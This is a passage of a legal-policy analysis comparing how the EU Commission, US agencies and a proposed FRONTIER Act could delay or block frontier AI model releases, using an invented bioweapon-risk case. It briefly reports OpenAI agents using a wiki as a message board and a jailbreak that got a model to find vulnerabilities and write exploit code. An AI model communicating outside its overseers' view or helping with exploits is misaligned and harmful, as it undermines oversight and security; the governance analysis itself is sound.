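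Articles 90 to 94 give the Commission no express power to order interim measures against a model, as it can in competition cases to freeze a situation while it investigates. For AI systems, Article 79 of the Act lets national authorities take "provisional measures", so the drafters knew how to grant such a power. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules, but these concern proceedings that may lead to a fine and probably could not create a new power to freeze a release. In practice the Commission would have to use (c), with the urgency exception, and lift the restriction later if the danger turned out to be small.

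Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, and the Act provides no exception for urgent cases. The EU courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine under their "unlimited jurisdiction".

To challenge the measure itself, a developer would rely on the general right to ask the EU's General Court to annul an act that has binding legal effects. The Commission might argue that a "request" has no such effects, but that looks weak when ignoring the request can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. The Commission would also have little reason to want to win on this point, since a judgment that the request isn't binding would severely weaken Article 93. Bringing a case doesn't suspend the measure, so the developer would have to ask separately for a stay and show, among other things, that waiting for the judgment would cause it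 serious and irreparable damage. Lost revenue alone rarely meets that test in EU courts.

### Can the Commission stop a launch in advance?

Article 93 clearly applies to a model that European customers are already using. It is much less certain that the Commission could use it against a model due for release the next day.

The AI Act can be read as putting unreleased models outside the Commission's authority, mainly because of Article 2(8). As the Commission quotes it in its questions and answers, that article exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exclusion. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that developers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

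A developer could also argue from the wording of Article 93 that the drafters wanted control of models after release and deliberately stopped short of a power to ban one outright. The article mentions recall, and a company can only recall something it has already supplied. Article 79 lets authorities "prohibit or restrict" the availability of AI systems, while Article 93 has only "restrict".

The Commission has a good answer to the point about research, because an order not to launch doesn't regulate research, testing or development. While the order was in force, the company would lose only the right to supply the model to customers. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a model in the EU, so a power to restrict "the making available" would seem to cover the first occasion as well as later ones.

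Other parts of the Act apply before launch. The duty to notify can arise during training, and Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development. The European Commission therefore considers that some duties apply during development to models intended for the market, despite the exclusion in Article 2(8). So the exclusion isn't absolute, but that doesn't mean the Commission can block a launch. A legislature might well want early warning from developers and still leave intervention until after release.

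The Act's purpose also favours the Commission, especially for open weights, which a developer can't recall. The Commission acknowledges in the same document that mitigation may be harder after an open-source release and that developers may need to deal with the risks before release. EU courts often prefer the reading that makes a law effective, but they also expect the law to be clear before anyone is punished for breaking it. A company fined for disobeying a pre-launch order would argue strongly that the Act was not clear enough.

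Both sides might avoid the argument if the model has legally reached the market before its public launch. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains how internal use could lead to this. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model with access to the company's code, computers and data is arguably part of such a system. If so, staff who use it for daily work in the EU could bring it within the Act weeks or months before any customer sees it.

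Under Recital 97, the obligations shouldn't apply to models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's questions and answers limit this exception to models without systemic risk, so it wouldn't help a frontier developer. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small controlled experiments from work aimed at improving a product. A model that a company builds to sell but also uses to write production code wouldn't qualify.

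The drawback of this reading is that it could make the model report due much earlier. In the invented case, staff begin using the model on 10 February. If some of them work in a Dublin office, the model might count as placed on the market that day, and the report would be due then instead of on 1 April. If all of them work in San Francisco, it's doubtful that the model is on the *Union* market at all. Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, and concedes that stretching "placing on the market" to cover it is an awkward fit with the phrase's ordinary meaning.

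The Commission regards the different stages of a model's development as one model. If a planned release is a further-trained version of a model that Europeans already use, the Commission could also argue that the model is already on the market and that it is only restricting a new version. This argument wouldn't work for a model from a fresh training run.

The Commission probably has the better case against a finished model with an announced EU launch date, mainly because the order would not affect research. Its case against a model still in training is weak. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This claim goes further than the text of Article 92, which doesn't mention release, and it depends on the same unresolved argument about Article 2(8). Developers may grant access voluntarily, and one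 that wants a smooth launch has reason to.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began to apply. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission described technical talks with developers as its first choice of tool and said this would not change in August. It would keep the formal powers for cases where talks weren't sufficient.

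The first formal step came within weeks. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model developers before the AI Office and dealt with the earlier contacts directly.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Most of the recipients that have been counted were therefore contacted over copyright and transparency, which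 have little to do with whether a model is too dangerous to release.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and press reports suggested that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

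On 11 September Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Regnier announced no measures against either company, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both.

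The Commission appears to have taken no public measure under Article 93 by early December, judging by Mätzler's analysis of 2 December, which was still about lessons from the August requests. Confidential talks may have changed what developers do, perhaps a great deal, but outsiders can't tell.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In the first four months, the Commission was cautious. Politics may be part of the reason. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Withdrawing a leading American model from Europe would provoke a much bigger dispute. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator to build a case that will survive in court,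 so the lack of a measure isn't yet good evidence that the Commission would be unwilling to take one.

### The invented case in Brussels

Suppose again that on 20 March 2027 the company finds that its model can help with a biological weapon and that the safeguards fail, but still plans to launch on 1 April. On 22 March an employee reports this through the whistleblower tool that the Commission opened with its new powers. The Act sets few time limits for the steps that follow, so the timetable below assumes everyone acts quickly.

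| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The employee's report reaches the AI Office |
| 24 March | The AI Office sends a request for information, with two weeks to answer |
| 1 April | The company launches the model and files its model report |
| 7 April | The company answers the request |
| 14 April | After consulting the member states, the Commission requests access to the model within a week |
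| 21 April to 12 May | The AI Office and outside experts test the model |
| 12 May | The Commission tells the company what measure it has in mind |
| 27 May | The ten working days for the company's comments end |
| 28 May | The Commission requests a restriction or withdrawal |

The measure comes eight weeks after launch. This schedule is optimistic because it allows three weeks for testing, less than the twenty business days the Code recommends for a developer's own evaluators.

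The AI Office could save time by skipping the request for information and investigating systemic risk directly. If it asked for access on 29 March and got it two days later, it would still have only a day to test the model before launch.

To act before 1 April, the Commission would have to treat the case as an emergency. On 31 March it could request a restriction under (c), using the employee's documents instead of an evaluation, and hear the company afterwards. This would rely on the most contested reading of its powers and on evidence it had held for nine days. The company might comply and launch only in the United States. If the company launched in the EU as well, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings and hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so the model could be on sale for months before the company paid anything.

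The AI Office's best chance came earlier, with the notification of 15 October. It could have used the autumn to agree on tests and asked for results as soon as training ended on 1 February. With the company's cooperation, the Office's experts could have had the model in early March and found the failing safeguards around the same time as the company did. The company might then have offered to keep the model out of the EU until the safeguards passed, and the Commission could have made that offer binding. Article 2(8) casts some doubt on such a decision too, but a company that had proposed the delay would be unlikely to challenge it.

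## US federal review without a statute: the voluntary 30 days and the June 2026 export order

The European Commission has an express power to restrict a model but has apparently not used it. In the United States, Congress has given no agency a specific power over frontier models, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models off the market within hours, and the White House got OpenAI to hold back a launch. Both happened within a month of an executive order that described federal review as voluntary.

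### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about protecting the government's own computers. Section 3 covers new AI models, but only their cyber capabilities.

It tells several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, then consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask during development whether its model will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early to secure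 critical infrastructure.

The federal threshold is secret, unlike the compute thresholds in state law, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

The order's 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes them the same way. News reports often describe them as a period before public release, but the public launch might come a day or months after the release to partners. The 30 days are a maximum ("up to"), so a developer who gives the government access for a weekend has done what the order describes. The developer doesn't have to wait for test results, and the government doesn't have to produce any.

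In the invented case, suppose the ten business customers who get the model on 1 March 2027 are the trusted partners. Thirty days before that is 30 January, two days before training ends, so the government could have the finished model for at most 28 days. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch on 1 April instead, the window would open on 2 March, when the customers were already using the model. The order's version is better for security because officials see the model before any outside company relies on it.

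Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for AI models. The clause stops officials from using section 3 as the legal source of a licensing scheme, but section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that a White House official later cited the order as barring any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, which overstates its effect. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer faced with a licence requirement, as Anthropic was ten days after the signing, couldn't sue under 3(c).

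### From 90 days to 30

The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* allowed the government up to 90 days, also before release to other trusted partners. The two texts are otherwise almost identical, and the draft already had the clause on licensing.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.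 The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied him beforehand, but according to an AFP story in The Standard, Musk and Meta said they had spoken to him only after he decided.

The industry was split. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). CNN reported that some companies in the talks, which it didn't name, wanted 14 days instead of 90, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Inside the administration, a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed. Semafor reported that the opponents were officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wanted Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

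The case for a shorter window was reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a developer who takes part releases later than one who doesn't, and that the government may lack the staff for long reviews. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that six models were released in a recent three-month period. If those releases were evenly spaced, reviewers would be reviewing about six models at any time under a 90-day window, two under a 30-day window and one under a 14-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the threat justified the draft's drawbacks.

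The 30 days in the signed order are about double what the companies had asked for and a third of the draft's figure. The number looks like a compromise, though none of these accounts identifies who proposed it. The signed order kept the draft's disclaimer unchanged, so it did no more than the draft to address Sacks's fear of a gradual move toward licensing.

### The unpublished framework

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it was complete but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as participants too.

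Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House still had no plans to publish the framework, and that participants were working largely from memory because officials had not let them scan or photograph the final document. Participants also had unanswered questions about how to approach the government, who would review the models and which models were covered. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies that they know a new one when they make it.

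Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from unnamed people at the August meetings, so the account may be incomplete. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either criterion. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. That makes the tests more relevant to the released product, but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

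The voluntary review excludes open models, although a review before release is most valuable for them because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. One argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary American process would never reach the leading Chinese open models, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but this doesn't justify leaving out open models from American companies.

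During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access, though Axios doesn't specify whose employees. If it means the developer's, the framework restricts internal use before release, which the state laws don't do. In the invented case, the staff who started using the model on 10 February might have to stop or cut back while officials tested it.

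It isn't clear which models have gone through the framework. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both came out before it was finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios' article that month mentions the launch but not whether the government had reviewed the model under the framework. Any review could easily have been kept confidential.

### Testing agreements and the White House accord

The government was already testing models before the executive order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release. CAISI focuses on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so its tests are broader than the NSA's benchmark. In early May, Google and Microsoft agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The announcement disappeared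 from the department's website within days, according to ITPro.

A developer has practical reasons to agree, since government testers may know about threats it can't see. But neither the agreements, as these sources describe them, nor the executive order gives CAISI the power to stop a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, as well as officials who have legal powers.

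On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it adds no power to delay or block a model. An auditor might still spot a danger early, and a company that ignored its promises would risk angering the White House, which had already shown it could act against a developer.

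### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

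Three days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times (2026).

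Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

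The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Sacks said the administration had first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company on the same Friday, so Anthropic probably had only hours of warning, if any.

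Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

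Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. The company also promised designated officials early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before broad release. This review is formally voluntary, like the one in the executive order, but Anthropic would find it hard to withdraw when it has just lost its best product for 18 days and could lose it again.

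### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. It takes effect immediately, without public rule-making. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

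Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

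The weakest part of the government's case is the claim that using a model remotely is an export. A Fable customer in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

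Section 744.22 is also an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because it targets military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including those with no link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for extending the provision that far.

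Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code could meet that definition. So some of a model's outputs might be exports even if access to the model isn't. A ban on all foreign access would then be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block those outputs.

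Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter named the models, not any outputs, and didn't identify the controlled items those outputs would help develop. It also considers an argument Commerce could make, that access gives away the technology because a rival can train its own model on a model's answers (distillation). But the regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

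Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay drew on the letter and found the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems the better assessment. Commerce could probably require a licence to send a model's weights abroad, but its power to control foreign customers' ordinary use of the model is doubtful.

A court may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic, the company with the most at stake,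 complied and negotiated. Its flagship products were offline and it had been threatened with criminal penalties, so it had good reason to comply even if its lawyers doubted that the order was lawful.

### Was the order justified on the facts?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. It also argued that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new frontier releases, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

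Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but there is some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Sacks described a much more serious flaw that made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. His case is slightly stronger because the report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells it computing power and so had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Officials who hear on a Friday that a model available to hundreds of millions of people can be used for hacking might reasonably suspend it first and check afterwards, since a false alarm would cause only a few weeks of disruption.

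That argument supports a short suspension better than it supports the two and a half weeks that passed before Fable's controls ended. Milder options included a deadline for a fix or a temporary limit on security-related requests. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the response was blunt because there was no trusted process for evaluating models and there were no proportionate remedies for problems. The order may also have slowed the fix, because at first it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models.

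Some observers suspected that the June order was a vendetta against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But a week after the order Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), and within two weeks Anthropic's main rival faced restrictions too.

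### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source quoted in the article attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

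OpenAI complied with the request because it saw this as the quickest route to a broad launch. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve individual customers. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

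After more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally right, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order.

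OpenAI probably didn't feel free to refuse, though. The request came less than two weeks after Commerce shut down a competitor's models by letter, and Lutnick personally told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with the model, but its public objections suggest it would have launched more widely without the request.

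### Blocking power without a notice law

| | Voluntary framework | Licence requirement for Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding? | No | Yes, if Commerce had the power | No |
| Public standard for the decision? | No | No | No |
| What if the government is silent? | Release may go ahead | No access for foreign nationals | Release may go ahead, though OpenAI waited |

In June 2026 the federal government blocked one model and delayed another, although no law required companies to give notice or wait before a release, and the government had not published a standard for models to meet. It learned about Fable's jailbreak from Amazon's research and about GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's previews. Its leverage came from an export statute that Congress wrote for other purposes and from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

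The letter to Anthropic also meant that, from 12 June, the company needed Commerce's approval before serving those two models to foreign users. Previously it could serve them unless the government stopped it. Commerce had no published deadline for answering, and the models would stay unavailable to those users until it did. The government had created this prior approval requirement ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any intention to do so.

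Commerce can act faster this way than the Commission. In the Brussels timetable for the hypothetical case, the Commission restricts the model on 28 May 2027, eight weeks after launch. If the employee's report of 22 March went to Washington instead, Commerce could send a letter the same week and keep the model from foreign users on launch day, without first finishing an evaluation or hearing the company's side.

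But such a letter has a narrower legal reach than the June shutdown suggests. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so they do not address a threat from inside the United States. Anthropic cut off Americans' access to Fable only because it couldn't tell them apart from other users. If the company in the invented case verified its customers' nationality, it could launch to US citizens and permanent residents on 1 April as planned, with safeguards it knew had failed.

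Companies also can't plan around a power with no published standard. Anthropic gave the government early access, went through its tests and, on one account, got its approval, but still lost both models three days after launch. Because the review had no legal effect, it didn't bind the government or protect the company. Some other developers may now share more with officials, hoping to avoid a surprise, while others may conclude that sharing test results only supplies evidence for a ban.

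Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing and for the government to be able to block models that the tests found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise argued that Congress has to set the standards and the procedure if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Bills introduced since then attempt to set both.

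## Emergency stop orders proposed in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the most detailed of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill has no waiting period. A developer would publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, the same wording used in the state laws. So the Secretary, despite having a strong power to block models, might learn of a dangerous one only once it was deployed.

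### What the Secretary would have to find

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws. The model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

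That is less strict than it sounds, because only the risk has to be present, not the harm. Suppose the model in the invented case gives expert help with a biological weapon and its safeguards fail, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. Commerce could argue that the risk is present as soon as the public can use the model. The company would reply that the word "imminent" adds nothing if it covers every existing risk. That reply has some force, because other parts of the bill treat imminent catastrophic risk as a special case. American courts now decide such questions without deferring to the agency, so Commerce couldn't count on them to accept its reading.

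The definition would also have mattered in the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so showing that a rival's chatbot provides it wouldn't be enough. Anthropic could still argue that help anyone can get from a rival's model is "publicly available" assistance.

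The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary would also have to apply them and attach the results. This duty wouldn't apply if the department never published any methods, which gives it a bad incentive not to publish them. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

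### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can issue the order immediately, explain the urgency in writing, and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no length for the notice period and doesn't forbid release during it. If a launch were two days away, the Secretary would have to issue the order immediately, or the developer could release the model during the notice period.

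An order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it avoids the uncertainty in EU law about stopping a model before launch. It can also restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block security-related requests to Fable and left the rest of the product running.

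The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by releasing a close copy under a new name.

Suppose the bill were fully in force and Commerce served an order in the invented case on 30 March 2027, two days before launch. If the developer used all ten days it has to apply for a hearing, the longest timetable would be:

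| Day | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 March | Commerce serves the provisional order |
| 10 | 9 April | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | 9 May | The Secretary's decision on the hearing is due |
| 45 | 14 May | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | 12 August | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing, but here that would be day 47, after the 45-day limit. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision comes by day 31 and the provisional order ends by day 38. Any final order would then end by day 128, about a week sooner. If the developer doesn't apply, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days for applying are over.

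The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, conducts the hearing. Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is better than the letter Anthropic got in June, which the company said contained no specifics, but the department would still be judging its own decision.

If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order ends and the developer can release the model. A final order is no longer possible, because it requires both a decision on the hearing and a provisional order still in force. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

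Delay helps the regulator more once an order is final. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but missing that deadline has no automatic effect.

### What the courts could do

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. On a literal reading, if Commerce let a provisional order lapse without a final one, no judge would ever review its factual basis. Commerce could therefore hold back a launch for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Fable was unavailable, on evidence that only its own officials had weighed. The Secretary would have to send the order to four congressional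 committees within three days, but the duty to publish applies only to final orders.

One reason to keep judges out at first is that the developer knows far more about the model on the first day than the department does, and a judge who lifted the order too early might allow the release of weights that nobody could recall. But this justifies a short delay in review better than a six-week one. A judge could, for example, examine the evidence privately after ten days and leave the order in place during the review.

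The federal district court in Washington would hear challenges to final orders and would have to set a timetable within ten days of a filing. The order would stay in force during the review unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a developer couldn't win merely by persuading the judge that the risk was somewhat lower than Commerce thought. Appeals would go to the federal appeals court in Washington, also on a fast schedule.

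Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million, with each day counted as a separate violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum daily fine equals about seven days' revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might treat the fine as a business expense. The criminal penalty is harder to ignore, because anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

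### Would it prevent another June?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any action outside its procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The provision seems to have been written with the June export order in mind.

The clause applies only if officials act "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could cite the same danger and avoid the words "catastrophic risk", and Anthropic would then have to prove that the stated reason wasn't the real one.

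The clause would also do little against informal pressure like the request that delayed GPT-5.6. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so a request could count. But a request is already unenforceable, and OpenAI, which wanted good relations with the White House, would probably not have sued over it. Still, the statute could let a company refuse with a little more confidence.

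### How Commerce could find out in time

Section 8 doesn't give the Secretary the power to demand test results or access to a model. Any early warning would come from duties elsewhere in the bill.

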